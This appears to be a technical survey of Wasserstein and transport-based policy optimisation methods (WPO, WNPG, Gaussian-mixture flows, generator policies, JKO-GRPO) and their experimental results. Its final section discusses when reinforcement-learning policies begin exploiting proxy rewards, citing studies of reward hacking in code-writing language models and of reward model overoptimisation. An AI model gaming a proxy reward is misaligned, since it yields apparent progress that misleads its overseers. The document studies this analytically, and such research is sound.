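The three updates differ for other families of policies. Suppose a motor can only push, and the policy draws its force a from an exponential distribution with mean β. Pfau and colleagues calculate that WPO changes β by the average of Q′(a), while the reparameterised update changes it by the average of Q′(a) · a/β.

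The difference between these formulas can cause WPO to make the policy worse. Let Q = −(a − 3)²/2, so the best force is 3. The average of Q under the policy is then −β² + 3β − 4.5, which is highest at β = 1.5. At β = 2 the reparameterised update is −1, which raises the average, but the WPO update is +1, which lowers it. WPO keeps raising β until it reaches 3, so training from β = 1 would reduce the average of Q from −2.5 to −4.5.

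With Q held fixed, the full flow always raises the average of Q, since every action climbs the slope. Its projection onto a restricted family of policies need not. Here the flow would gather all the forces around 3, but an exponential policy can only raise its mean by also stretching its tail. (The exponential density is also positive at the edge of its range, a = 0, so the boundary term in the derivation does not vanish. Keeping that term changes the update to −β, which shrinks the policy towards zero force and eventually brings the average of Q back to −4.5.)

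A policy with two humps gives a more favourable example. Pfau and colleagues used Q = a² − a⁴/100, which has equal peaks near −7.1 and 7.1, and a policy that mixes two Gaussians equally, with means starting at −1 and 1. The reparameterised gradient does not apply directly, because the choice between the Gaussians is discrete and cannot be differentiated. They therefore compared WPO with the ordinary policy gradient, using 1,024 sampled actions per update. WPO converged faster, fluctuated less near the peaks and settled one Gaussian on each. They report that the policy widened early in training, while its means were still in the valley where Q curves upwards. WPO found both peaks only from a symmetrical start, which fits the flow's tendency to move each action uphill to the nearest peak. The example uses one value function in one dimension, so it illustrates a difference in behaviour but does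 not measure how often that difference would help.

### The working algorithm

F makes the full update impractical for a large network. The policy network that Pfau and colleagues used has nearly 100,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, so F would have about ten billion entries. Dropping F altogether is dangerous, because the mixed derivative for the mean is 1/σ², which is 10,000 when σ is 0.01 and grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic.

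Their solution is to restrict the algorithm to Gaussian policies with independent components, and to multiply the derivatives for each mean by σ² and for each spread by σ²/2. This cancels the dangerous factor and gives exactly the Gaussian updates in the table above. The rescaling ignores the part of F that depends on how the network's weights determine the mean and spread.

Training then repeats these steps:

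1. Draw a batch of states from a buffer that holds up to two million past transitions.
2. Train the critic to predict the rewards of the next five steps plus its own estimate of the value after that.
3. In each state, sample 30 new actions from the current policy, compute the critic's slope at each one, and average the resulting updates.
4. Add the gradient of a penalty on KL divergence from a stored copy of the policy, and change the weights.
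5. After every 100 updates, replace the stored copy with the current policy.

The states may come from much older policies, but step 3 always samples actions from the current policy, so the update needs no probability ratios to correct for outdated actions.

With the variance rescaling, the reward part of this algorithm is the same as the reparameterised gradient for every sampled action. The experiments with Gaussian policies therefore test a known update direction, a KL penalty and a particular way of training the critic together. They cannot show the benefits expected from the derivation for other families of policies.

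Pfau and colleagues also tried replacing each slope by its cube root, so that a slope of 1,000 counts as 10. This limits the size of the update where Q changes abruptly. The result is still a transport update, but its ground cost grows with the fourth power of the distance an action moves instead of the square.

### A KL limit on every step

Despite its name, the working algorithm limits its steps with a KL divergence penalty (step 4), not a Wasserstein one. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* describes it as replacing KL with Wasserstein distance, which is not true of this penalty. Zhu and colleagues distinguish its Wasserstein derivation from its KL trust region. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that a Wasserstein penalty would be more mathematically consistent, but leave it to future work because KL performed well.

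Without the penalty, WPO collapsed early onto a deterministic policy and failed to learn in the paper's experiments, especially in the fusion task described below. The formula for the spread suggests a mechanism. If Q curves downwards around the current mean, the policy narrows exponentially. A narrow policy collects data on only a small range of actions, so the critic gets little data about any better actions elsewhere. The basic update widens the policy again only if the curvature changes sign.

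For the robot tasks, Pfau and colleagues put separate penalties on changes in the policy's mean and standard deviation, with weights of about 0.69 and 10,000. Moving the mean of one action component by a tenth of its standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.003. Reducing the standard deviation by a tenth gives a divergence of 0.012 and a penalty of about 119. The penalty on the standard deviation clearly improved stability, while the penalty on the mean mostly slowed learning.

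Even the small weight on the mean has a large effect once the policy is narrow. If Q has constant slope g, the penalised objective is highest when the mean has moved by g · σ²/0.69 from the stored copy. With g = 1, that distance is 1.4 for σ = 1 but about 0.00014 for σ = 0.01. The KL penalty thus removes much of the difference between transport and KL methods when the policy is almost deterministic, which is where that difference should be largest.

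### Robot control tasks

The main tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated bodies range from a pendulum to a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom. Pfau and colleagues ran WPO on 49 tasks with ten random seeds each, using the same settings for every task, and compared it with DDPG, SAC and MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation).

MPO is the most informative comparison for the choice between transport and reweighting. It reweights sampled actions in proportion to exp(Q/τ) and trains the policy towards the weighted sample, with a KL limit on each update. DDPG, SAC and WPO instead move actions along the gradient of Q.

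No algorithm was best on every task. WPO made progress on nearly all of them and usually came close to the best method. DDPG struggled on many of the cart-and-pole and point-mass tasks, and SAC struggled on the acrobot and humanoid tasks. On the humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, neither DDPG nor SAC began to learn, while WPO improved on every task and learned the walking task more quickly than MPO at first.

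On Dog, a simulated four-legged animal, WPO reached about the same final reward as the best methods but often took longer. Dog is the only body in the collection for which the policy doesn't observe the full physical state, and Pfau and colleagues suggest that WPO may have trouble with such partial observation. Another possible cause is the choice of network activations and the scaling of slopes. In a test with three seeds, smoother activations and cube-root slopes appeared to help on Dog, but they may have worsened performance on the large humanoid.

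The poor results of DDPG and SAC show that following the gradient of Q is not enough for reliable learning. The shared settings may explain some of these results, because SAC was very sensitive to the weight of its entropy bonus and no single value suited every task. The comparison with MPO is more careful, because Pfau and colleagues also ran MPO with WPO's penalty settings and with variance rescaling, and found little change. The critics still differed in how they estimated the value of a later state. WPO's critic took the highest value among several sampled actions, whereas MPO's took a soft maximum.

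### Many action dimensions

To test larger action spaces, Pfau and colleagues trained one policy to control one, three or five copies of a humanoid that has to stand up. Each humanoid has 21 action dimensions, so the totals are 21, 63 and 105 (the paper prints 65 for three copies). The combined reward is a smooth version of the lowest individual reward, so the policy cannot score highly by getting only one humanoid to stand.

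With a single humanoid, WPO, MPO and DDPG performed similarly, and SAC ended with a lower reward. As the number of humanoid copies grew, WPO started to improve before MPO, and MPO before DDPG. WPO's lead in learning speed was largest with five copies, although all the methods reached similar final rewards.

This fits the calculation about sampling noise, since MPO uses only the values of 30 sampled actions, which cover a 105-dimensional space very thinly. But DDPG also uses the slope of Q and learned more slowly than MPO, so WPO's advantage must also depend on something else, perhaps the learned spread or the KL penalty. The copies are physically independent, and only the reward connects them. In a single machine with 105 interacting motors, the slopes of the action values could be much harder for a critic to learn. Each setting had five seeds.

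### Controlling a simulated fusion plasma

The last experiment is to control a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnets. Researchers had previously used MPO to control a real one, the TCV in Switzerland. In the simulation, the policy receives 93 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times in one simulated second. The reward depends mainly on how closely the plasma's shape and current match their targets.

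Pfau and colleagues used WPO with cube-root slopes and gave WPO and MPO the same hard KL limits, 0.00005 for the mean and 0.0000001 for the spread. In a single action component, these limits would let the mean move by 1 per cent of the spread, and the spread change by about 0.03 per cent, relative to the stored policy. WPO earned a slightly higher reward than MPO on a version of the task that demanded greater precision, and about the same reward on the original version.

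The policies differed more, with WPO's average standard deviation falling steadily during training while MPO's stayed roughly constant. Both methods had the same limits on the spread, so the limits cannot explain the difference. The transport and reweighting flows differ in the same way on a smooth peak. Reweighting slows as the policy narrows, because the sampled actions then have nearly the same value and so receive nearly the same weight.

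A deterministic policy is a sensible result here, because no random policy can beat the best deterministic one in a fully observed task. The experiment also shows that the KL limit only delays the narrowing. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how soon the critic becomes accurate around the best actions.

### Later tests of WPO

Independent results from later papers are less favourable, although none repeats the original experiments. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* compares WPO with its own method, SAC and PPO on six simulated bodies, training each slope-based method for one million steps. WPO was unstable on Humanoid and Swimmer and failed to learn on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that must touch a target.

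The settings may account for much of this. The competing method took the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard protection against overestimated values, while WPO had only one critic. A single-critic version of the competing method still beat WPO on most tasks, so the second critic does not fully explain the result. The paper says that its WPO settings follow the original, but it lists KL penalty weights of 0.001 for both the mean and the spread. If the weights are defined as in the original paper, the penalty on the spread was ten million times weaker than in the original, which would have left WPO with almost no protection against early collapse. The critic also looked one step ahead instead of five, and the code was a public version that differs from the one used for the original results. The main learning curves appear to come from a single training run per task.

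*Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, 2025) tests the missing protection more closely. It compares plain WPO on twelve control tasks with a version that adds an entropy bonus, whose temperature τ adjusts automatically during training. The two versions otherwise used the same code. The entropy version was more stable and scored higher overall.

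For a Gaussian policy, the bonus adds τ/σ to the update for the spread σ, and this term grows as the policy narrows. If Q has curvature −c around its peak, the total update is τ/σ − cσ, which is zero when σ = √(τ/c). With τ = 0.01 and c = 1, the spread settles at 0.1 instead of shrinking towards zero. The convergence proofs of Šiška and Zhang and of Zhu, Gao and Li also rely on such a bonus, which the original WPO lacks.

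Even with the bonus, WPO scored below REPPO on the same tasks. REPPO also follows the critic's slope under KL limits, but through the reparameterised gradient. Sanokowski and colleagues built both versions of WPO on REPPO's code, so the gap is hard to attribute to a poor choice of critic or training loop.

A KL limit may be only loosely enforced in practice. In a small experiment described in the personal blog post *Wasserstein gradient flows meet policy optimization*, Bashir implemented WPO and trained it to swing up a pendulum, using five KL limits between 0.001 and 0.05 with five seeds each. Of the 25 runs, 17 succeeded. The tightest limit did worst, with two successes out of five, but there were too few runs to establish a trend. In every run the measured KL divergence far exceeded its limit, ending between 100 and 300. The penalty weight rose during training, but too slowly to enforce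 the limit. The code excerpt in the post also lacks the variance rescaling, so its updates to the mean would grow as 1/σ² as the policy narrowed, which could explain divergences of this size.

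## Wasserstein steps for other kinds of policy

WPO needs a critic's slope and a formula for the policy's log-density, and its working algorithm only handles Gaussians with independent components. Many policies don't meet these conditions, such as a robot controller that combines several Gaussians, or a neural network that turns random noise into actions whose density is impractical to compute. Some training methods also have no critic, only a score for each finished attempt. Researchers have adapted transport updates to each of these cases.

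### Rescaling an ordinary gradient

The ordinary policy gradient, g, gives the rate at which the expected return rises with each parameter. A small change in one parameter may barely affect the policy, while the same change in another alters it completely. A *natural gradient* corrects for this by charging each parameter change u for the change in policy that it causes. For small u, both measures of that change are quadratic:

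W2² ≈ uᵀBu and KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu.

TRPO relies on the Fisher natural gradient, F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher information matrix from the WPO update. *Efficient Wasserstein Natural Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2020) replaces F with its transport counterpart, the Wasserstein information matrix B. The resulting update, B⁻¹g, is the u that maximises 2gᵀu − uᵀBu, and it takes a small step in any parameter that moves actions a long way.

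For a Gaussian described by its mean and spread σ, B is the identity matrix, so B⁻¹g is the plain gradient, which on average equals the WPO update. The algorithm can estimate g from returns and log-probabilities alone, so this update doesn't need the critic's slope, but it has the sampling noise of that estimate. The Fisher version, like other KL updates, slows down as the policy narrows.

The effect is large when the best policy is deterministic. In the earlier example with Q = −a²/2, the two versions shrink the spread at the same rates as the transport and reweighting flows. If the mean is already at the peak, reducing the gap between the average Q and its maximum to a ten-thousandth of its starting value takes t = 4.6 for the Wasserstein version and t = 9,999 for the Fisher version. A further ten-thousandfold reduction doubles the total Wasserstein time and multiplies the total Fisher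 time by about ten thousand. Changing units rescales time for the Wasserstein version, but it can't turn one kind of decay into the other.

Moskovitz and colleagues observed the same pattern in a test with a 100-dimensional Gaussian and an objective with ripples around its peak. The Fisher version was faster at first but slowed and ended with an error of about 10⁻⁴. The Wasserstein version started more slowly but reached 10⁻⁸ when the parameters were the logarithms of the variances. With the variances themselves as parameters, its error was about 10⁻⁶, because a natural gradient is independent of the choice of parameters only in the limit of tiny steps. The test used exact formulas, with no critic and no sampling error. In real training, fast narrowing can also fix the policy on the wrong action, as happened to WPO without its KL penalty.

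For a neural network, B has no simple formula. Moskovitz and colleagues estimate it with a small set of M test functions, typically about ten, that they build from sampled behaviour. Let J record how the average of each test function changes with each parameter, and let L record how similar the slopes of the test functions are. The step is then

(1/ε) · [ g − Jᵀ (JJᵀ + εL)⁻¹ J g ],

where ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The only matrix to invert is M by M, which makes the method cheap. But the estimate of B has rank at most M, so with ten test functions the correction acts on at most ten directions in a parameter space with thousands. In all other directions, the method takes an ordinary gradient step, scaled by 1/ε.

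The resulting algorithm, WNPG, is one of the two earlier Wasserstein methods that Song and Terpin include in their comparisons. Like BGPG, it measures distance between descriptions of whole attempts, such as the list of actions. Moskovitz and colleagues tested it on six simulated control tasks with five seeds each, both alone and with BGPG's penalty. The table gives final average returns, with standard deviations where the paper reports them.

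| Task | WNPG with BGPG's penalty | WNPG | BGPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 740 ± 81 | 683 | 653 | 516 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,818 ± 80 | 1,655 | 1,669 | 1,413 |
| Ant | 2,073 ± 85 | 1,844 | 1,736 | 1,627 |
| Reacher | 4.4 ± 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Double pendulum | 7,255 ± 419 | 6,741 | 6,526 | 4,401 |
| Hopper | 2,440 ± 394 | 2,235 | 1,934 | 1,890 |

The combination did best on every task, but it needed more computation and so earned less reward per minute than WNPG on several of them. The gaps between WNPG and BGPG are mostly small compared with the paper's standard deviations. None of the baselines used a Fisher natural gradient, so only the Gaussian test compares the two geometries.

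### Moving a mixture of Gaussians

Robots often learn a first version of a skill from human demonstrations. A *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of Gaussians, can represent such a skill compactly, with each component covering part of a movement. Ziesche and Rozo (2023), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Optimizing Gaussian Mixture Policies*, fit a mixture to the positions and velocities in the demonstrations. Conditioning this mixture on a position gives a mixture over velocities, which serves as the policy. Reinforcement learning then adapts the mixture to a new target or obstacle.

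The exact W2 distance between two mixtures has no formula, so Ziesche and Rozo use an approximation that treats each component as a single item to move:

D² = the least possible Σ P(i, j) · W2²(old component i, new component j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that goes from component i to component j. The amounts have to match the old and new weights, as in any coupling. D is never smaller than the true W2, because it considers only some of the possible transport plans.

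Suppose a torque policy has two components of spread 1, with means 0 and 10 and equal weights. One update shifts both means up by 1, and another changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6.

| Change | KL (old ‖ new) | D² |
|---|---|---|
| shift both means by 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| change the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 10 |

Measured by KL, the shift is about 25 times larger than the change of weights. Measured by D², it is ten times smaller, because changing the weights moves a tenth of the probability a distance of 10. A transport limit on a mixture therefore favours moving the components over changing their weights.

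The algorithm alternates between the two kinds of change. It first moves the means and covariances along their gradients in W2 geometry, which for a one-dimensional component are the plain gradients in mean and spread. A line search shortens the step until D is within a set limit. The algorithm then updates the weights with a JKO step, which it solves by gradient descent. All the gradients come from returns and log-probabilities, so the method needs no critic.

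Ziesche and Rozo tested the method on three two-dimensional tasks with five runs each. In the first, a simulated robot had to reach a new target, and in the second it had to pass between two new obstacles. In the third, the demonstrations led to two goals, and the robot had to choose one. The transport method had a 100 per cent success rate on all three tasks and took about 70,000 environment steps on the first. PPO also succeeded on the obstacle task but needed six times as many steps. SAC-GMM, which uses soft actor-critic to adjust a mixture, averaged 80 per cent on the obstacle task and failed on the other two.

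These gaps are weak evidence about the distance measure, because PPO and SAC trained a separate neural network that proposed corrections to the mixture's parameters, while the transport method changed the parameters directly. The actions had only two dimensions, so the tests also don't show how well the noisy gradient estimates would work on a robot with more action dimensions.

Ziesche and Rozo report that the weight updates and the component updates sometimes worked against each other. For future work, they suggest a combined geometry in which components move by transport and their weights change by reweighting. That would remove the large penalty on switching in the example above.

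### A generator without a density

A network can represent more varied policies if it takes random noise z as an extra input and outputs an action a = g(s, z). The algorithm can sample from such a *generator* easily, but it usually can't compute the probability density of a given action. This rules out the usual KL penalty, the probability ratio in PPO and the WPO update.

The method in *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* compares the old and new generators on the same noise. Its transport step maximises

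the average over z of Q(s, g_new(s, z)) − | g_new(s, z) − g_old(s, z) |² / (2h).

Pairing the two actions that come from the same z gives a coupling, so the penalty is never smaller than the true transport cost. The paper proves that the problem has the same solution as the exact JKO step if the generator can send each noise value to any action. With a less flexible network, the penalty may include movement that doesn't change the policy. For example, if z is a standard Gaussian, the generators z and −z give the same policy, so the W2 distance between them is zero, but the average squared difference between their actions is 4. The method handles entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the actions after the transport step.

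The paper's convergence theorem allows a constant step size, whereas that of Song and colleagues needs the transport penalty to fade to zero. It assumes bounded rewards and actions, exact action values, and policies that satisfy a *transport inequality* with constant λ:

W2²(q, p) ≤ (2/λ) · KL(q ‖ p), for each policy p along the path and any other distribution q.

With a step size of 1/(γλτ), each update multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, where the error is the gap in return plus λτ/2 times the average squared W2 distance from the best policy. With γ = 0.99, the bound halves every 69 updates. An imperfect critic adds a term to the bound for errors in its values and slopes, but these errors don't build up across updates.

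The experiments used a step size of 0.1, much smaller than the theorem's. A Gaussian of spread s has λ = 1/s², so a spread of 0.1 gives λ = 100. With the paper's temperature τ of 0.0001, the theorem's step size would then be about 100.

The practical algorithm also differs from the step in the theorem. For each sampled action a, it sets a target of a + h · Q′(a) plus noise, then takes one gradient step to move the generator towards that target. The step starts from the parameters that produced a, where the penalty on movement has zero slope. As written, the pseudocode therefore follows the reparameterised gradient on average, and the learning rate, not the transport penalty, limits the change. The noise in the targets also averages out instead of widening the policy. A separate entropy bonus in the reward encourages variety. To calculate it, the algorithm approximates the unknown density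 with small Gaussians around sampled actions.

This helps explain the results on six simulated bodies. With a Gaussian policy, the method performed about as well as SAC, which also follows the reparameterised gradient. With a generator, it reached higher returns than SAC, PPO and WPO on nearly every task, and it also beat SAC when one policy controlled several humanoids at once. The Gaussian and generator versions share the same update, so the improvement appears to come from the richer policy rather than the distance measure.

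On Humanoid, the generator worked well with 10 to 100 noise inputs but learned more slowly with 1 or 150. The paper trains its own two methods with five seeds but doesn't report doing the same for the baselines. It also switches off SAC's automatic tuning of the entropy bonus, which may have made SAC perform worse.

### Flow-matching policies

*Flow matching* builds a similar map from noise to actions in many small steps. The policy starts from Gaussian noise x and follows

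dx/du = v(x, u, s)

from u = 0 to u = 1, where v is a neural network and s is the robot's observation. The end point is the action. To train v, an algorithm draws a straight line from a random noise vector to an action from a demonstration. At a random point on the line, v learns to predict the vector from the noise to the action.

Some recent robot controllers work this way, including the vision-language-action model π0.5, which takes camera images, joint readings and a written instruction, and outputs a *chunk* of several consecutive actions. Calculating the density of a chunk would require integrating the divergence of v along the whole path, which is too slow for training. Flow-GRPO avoids this by adding Gaussian noise during sampling. Each noisy step then has a known probability, so the algorithm can use PPO's clipped ratio.

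Flow-GRPO also works without a critic. It makes several attempts from the same state and computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage only at the sampled actions, so a transport update has no gradient with respect to the action to follow.

### Transport within a group

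*JKO-GRPO* constructs a direction of movement from the group itself. Let x(1), …, x(n) be the sampled chunks and A(1), …, A(n) their advantages. If actions may move only to other members of the group, the JKO step has an exact solution. Action i goes to the j with the highest value of

A(j) − |x(i) − x(j)|² / (2h).

This is the transport rule for finite action sets, applied to the sampled chunks. A chunk moves only if another chunk's advantage exceeds its own by more than the transport cost.

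Because the advantages are noisy estimates, the method softens the choice:

w(i, j) proportional to exp( [ A(j) − |x(i) − x(j)|² / (2h) ] / κ ),

y(i) = Σ w(i, j) · x(j), summed over j.

The target y(i) is a weighted average of the group's actions, and κ, set to 0.05, controls the softness of the weighting. When h is very large, every action gets the same target because distance no longer matters, and when h is very small, no action moves. A target always lies within the region the samples span, so this term can't send actions beyond them, whereas a critic's gradient can.

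In the robot tasks, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a share p of the group succeeds, the advantage of a success is 1/√(p(1 − p)) higher than that of a failure. At h = 1, a failed action can move to a success within a distance of 2 when half the group succeeds, and within about 2.5 when one of eight does. In effect, each failure moves towards the nearest success if one is close enough, while the successful actions stay where they are.

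Suppose a robot is heading towards an obstacle, and three chunks steer it with values of −1, 0 and 1. The chunks at −1 and 1 pass the obstacle on either side and succeed, while the chunk at 0 goes straight ahead and fails. The two successes are equally far from 0, so the soft target is their average, 0, and the failed chunk doesn't move. The hard rule would move it to one side. With κ = 0.05, two successes balance like this only if they are almost equally far from the failed chunk, which should be uncommon for chunks of 35 numbers, the size in the main experiment.

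Training reruns the sampler from the noise that produced x(i) and penalises the squared distance between its output and y(i). The full objective adds this transport term to the clipped Flow-GRPO objective, so the method combines transport with reweighting. It has no reference penalty, so the objective does not penalise total distance from the starting policy.

On the robots, the transport term pairs rewards with actions that differ slightly from the ones the robot took. The robot executes a chunk that includes random noise from one sampling step, while the transport term uses the noise-free chunk from the same starting point.

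The method also compares actions later in an attempt by restoring the simulator to a randomly chosen earlier moment and sampling eight continuations. Real robots can't be reset this exactly.

### Results on robot tasks

The main test was ManiSkill, a simulated pick-and-place benchmark. The policy was a π0.5 model already trained on demonstrations, and it had succeeded on 56.2 per cent of 2,048 test layouts. Each training iteration used 512 attempts. The table gives success rates as percentages.

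| Iteration | Flow-GRPO | JKO-GRPO | JKO-GRPO without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 81.7 |
| 200 | 79.5 | 89.6 | 84.5 |
| 400 | 84.7 | 90.3 | not reported |

The final lead of 5.6 points is well beyond the evaluation's sampling error of about 0.8 points per policy. Some test layouts could also occur in training, but the result was almost the same on entirely new layouts, at 90.6 against 84.1 per cent. JKO-GRPO also did better in all 13 scenes with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or starting positions, averaging 70.4 per cent against 61.9. At iteration 200, most of the improvement came from grasping, as the share of attempts in which the robot never held the object securely fell from 14.1 to 5.8 per cent.

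Every robot result comes from one training run, and the ablations suggest that runs can differ by several points. At iteration 400, versions with zero, one, two and four restart points per attempt scored 89.2, 85.5, 87.6 and 90.3 per cent. All four included the transport term, yet the version with one restart point finished only 0.8 points above Flow-GRPO. Either using one restart point lowers the score, or chance explains much of the spread.

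Another ablation trained the policy towards successful chunks in the same group regardless of their distance, which helps to separate the effect of distance from that of imitating success. Without restart points, this scored 81.4 per cent at iteration 160, compared with 79.0 for Flow-GRPO and 83.6 for the transport targets, so about half of the gain did not depend on distance. With 320 attempts per iteration instead of 512, a version that imitated every chunk of the successful attempts scored 80.9, almost the same as the 81.0 for the transport targets.

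On two other benchmarks the methods scored nearly the same. JKO-GRPO averaged 84.5 per cent on the four LIBERO suites against 83.8 for Flow-GRPO, and 62.0 on MetaWorld against 61.0. With 500 test states, sampling error alone is about two points for each MetaWorld score. The researchers also chose the transport settings by their success rate on the same states used for the reported scores, which favours the new method.

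The only evidence from repeated training comes from a small two-dimensional task, where the policy must place a point near a given goal. Across nine combinations of three starting models and three training seeds, the transport term raised average success from 72.1 to 85.8 per cent, with improvements in seven of the nine. Training took 54 per cent longer on this task, but only about 7 per cent longer on ManiSkill, where simulating the robot takes most of the time.

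### Why the method keeps its clipping

The last column of the ManiSkill table shows results with the transport term but without the limit on probability ratios. Success was 4.5 points higher at iteration 80 and 5.1 points lower at iteration 200. The reversal could partly be chance, since each version was run only once, but *JKO-GRPO* gives a sound reason to keep both restraints. The transport term penalises moving an action a long way but doesn't limit how much its likelihood ratio changes.

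If the noise added during sampling has a small spread, even a tiny shift of the mean gives a large KL divergence, as with the nearly deterministic torque policies earlier. The clipped objective reuses each batch for several gradient steps and relies on the probability ratios between the new and old policies, so a small shift can make the old data unreliable.

Without clipping, late progress was slower, but success still rose from 81.7 to 84.5 per cent. The slower progress was not reward exploitation, because the training reward was task success, the same quantity that the evaluation measured. The robot experiments therefore test how well the methods learn, with no gap between proxy and true reward for a policy to exploit. The same is true of the simulated control tasks for WNPG and the generator method, where the reported score is the return that training optimised.

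## What it means for a policy to drift quickly

Whether Wasserstein updates make a policy exploit its reward sooner than KL updates do depends on how we define the start of exploitation and how we measure the amount of training before it.

If an experiment tracks true reward throughout training, exploitation begins when true reward stops rising while proxy reward still climbs. If it can only label individual attempts as honest or exploiting, researchers have to choose what share of exploiting attempts marks the start. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of language models that learn to write code, uses the first update at which at least half of the attempts exploit the reward.

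### Four clocks

The simplest way to time a policy's drift is to count *updates*. Counting *environment samples*, the attempts the policy makes during training, better reflects the resources training uses. *Distance from the starting policy*, in KL or Wasserstein terms, measures how far behaviour has moved from what the designers last examined. *Proxy reward gained* measures how much apparent progress training produces before that progress stops being real.

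The clocks can give conflicting results. In this made-up example, two methods optimise the same proxy, and each row shows one clock's reading when true reward starts to fall.

| Clock | Method A | Method B | Exploits sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 200 | 400 | A |
| Environment samples | 200,000 | 100,000 | B |
| KL from the starting policy | 20 | 8 | B |
| W2 from the starting policy | 3 | 5 | A |
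| Proxy reward gained | 6 | 9 | A |

Method A uses 1,000 samples per update and method B uses 250, so the order of the two methods reverses between the first two rows. The KL and W2 rows also rank the methods differently, because A's policy is narrower and a shorter movement produces a larger KL divergence. B would look safer in a paper that plotted drift only against updates, and A in one that plotted only KL.

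Deng and colleagues report that raising the number of attempts per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 tended to make exploitation begin after fewer updates. But an update with 64 attempts per prompt uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so exploitation would have to begin in less than a quarter as many updates to also begin after fewer samples.

### Limiting each step and penalising the total

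A trust region limits how far a policy moves in each update, while a reference penalty penalises its total distance from a fixed policy. Take a Gaussian policy whose standard deviation stays at 1, and a trust region that allows a KL divergence of 0.01 per update. The KL divergence here is half the squared shift of the mean, so the mean can move about 0.141 in one update. A hundred such updates in the same direction move it about 14.1, which brings the KL divergence from the starting policy to 100. That is ten thousand times the limit on one update, because KL grows with the square of the distance.

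If each update instead went up or down at random, the typical distance after a hundred updates would be only 1.41 and the average KL divergence would be 1. Real training can be much closer to the first case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that, without a reference penalty, a language model's KL divergence from its starting point grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

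Suppose the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit that the mean moves, and training subtracts 0.5 times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The objective is then m − m²/4, which is highest at m = 2. The mean reaches 2 in 15 updates under the trust region above, and in 29 if the KL limit is a quarter as large. Without the reference penalty, the mean would keep increasing. In this example, the trust region affects only how fast the policy reaches the endpoint set by the reference penalty.

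The difference is which policy the formula measures distance from, not whether it uses a hard limit or a penalty. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty between successive policies can reproduce the gradient of PPO's clipped objective exactly, if the penalty's weight varies from sample to sample. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces a hard cut-off with a smooth penalty that pushes a token's probability back once it has moved too far. Both penalties restrain single steps, because they measure distance from the policy that generated the latest data.

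*Reference resets* are an intermediate design in which training uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives that the best policy after i rounds is the one that a fixed reference with a penalty i times weaker would give. In the example, each round moves the mean by 2, so five rounds take it to 10, the same stopping point as a fixed reference with a fifth of the penalty weight.

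### When the policy narrows

The hundred-step calculation kept the policy's spread at 1. For narrower policies, the number of updates needed to cover the same distance differs greatly between the two kinds of limit.

| Spread | Largest move, KL limit 0.01 | Updates to move by 1 | Largest move, W2 limit 0.141 | Updates to move by 1 | KL of that W2 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 8 | 0.141 | 8 | 0.01 |
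| 0.1 | 0.014 | 71 | 0.141 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 708 | 0.141 | 8 | 100 |

Because KL steps shrink with the spread, a KL trust region can also limit total movement. If the spread shrinks by 5 per cent with every update, the largest permitted moves add up to 0.141 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 2.83. The mean can never get further than that from its start unless the policy widens again. Under the Wasserstein limit, it can be about 14 away after a hundred updates.

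A KL reference penalty behaves differently. Training systems usually penalise KL(current ‖ start), and this order divides the squared shift of the mean by twice the *starting* policy's variance. If the starting spread is 1, moving the mean by 2 adds 2 to the divergence, however narrow the current policy has become. Narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.1 adds a separate 1.8.

### Overoptimisation curves

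The best-known measurements of exploitation track it against the policy's distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues needed a true reward that was easy to compute, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO to train a language model against each proxy.

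True reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

R = d · (α − β · log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. By this formula the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has vanished at exp(α/β). The second distance is e times the first, so the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and returns to its starting level at 148. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to the start.

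Larger proxies had a smaller β and almost the same α, which puts the peak later and higher. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for a thousand answers. True reward rose and fell at much smaller KL divergences than under reinforcement learning. When true reward was plotted against proxy reward, the two methods looked alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, because a change unrelated to the reward increases KL without exploiting the proxy. The same caution applies to comparing transport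 with reweighting, because KL grows at very different rates under the two once a policy is narrow.

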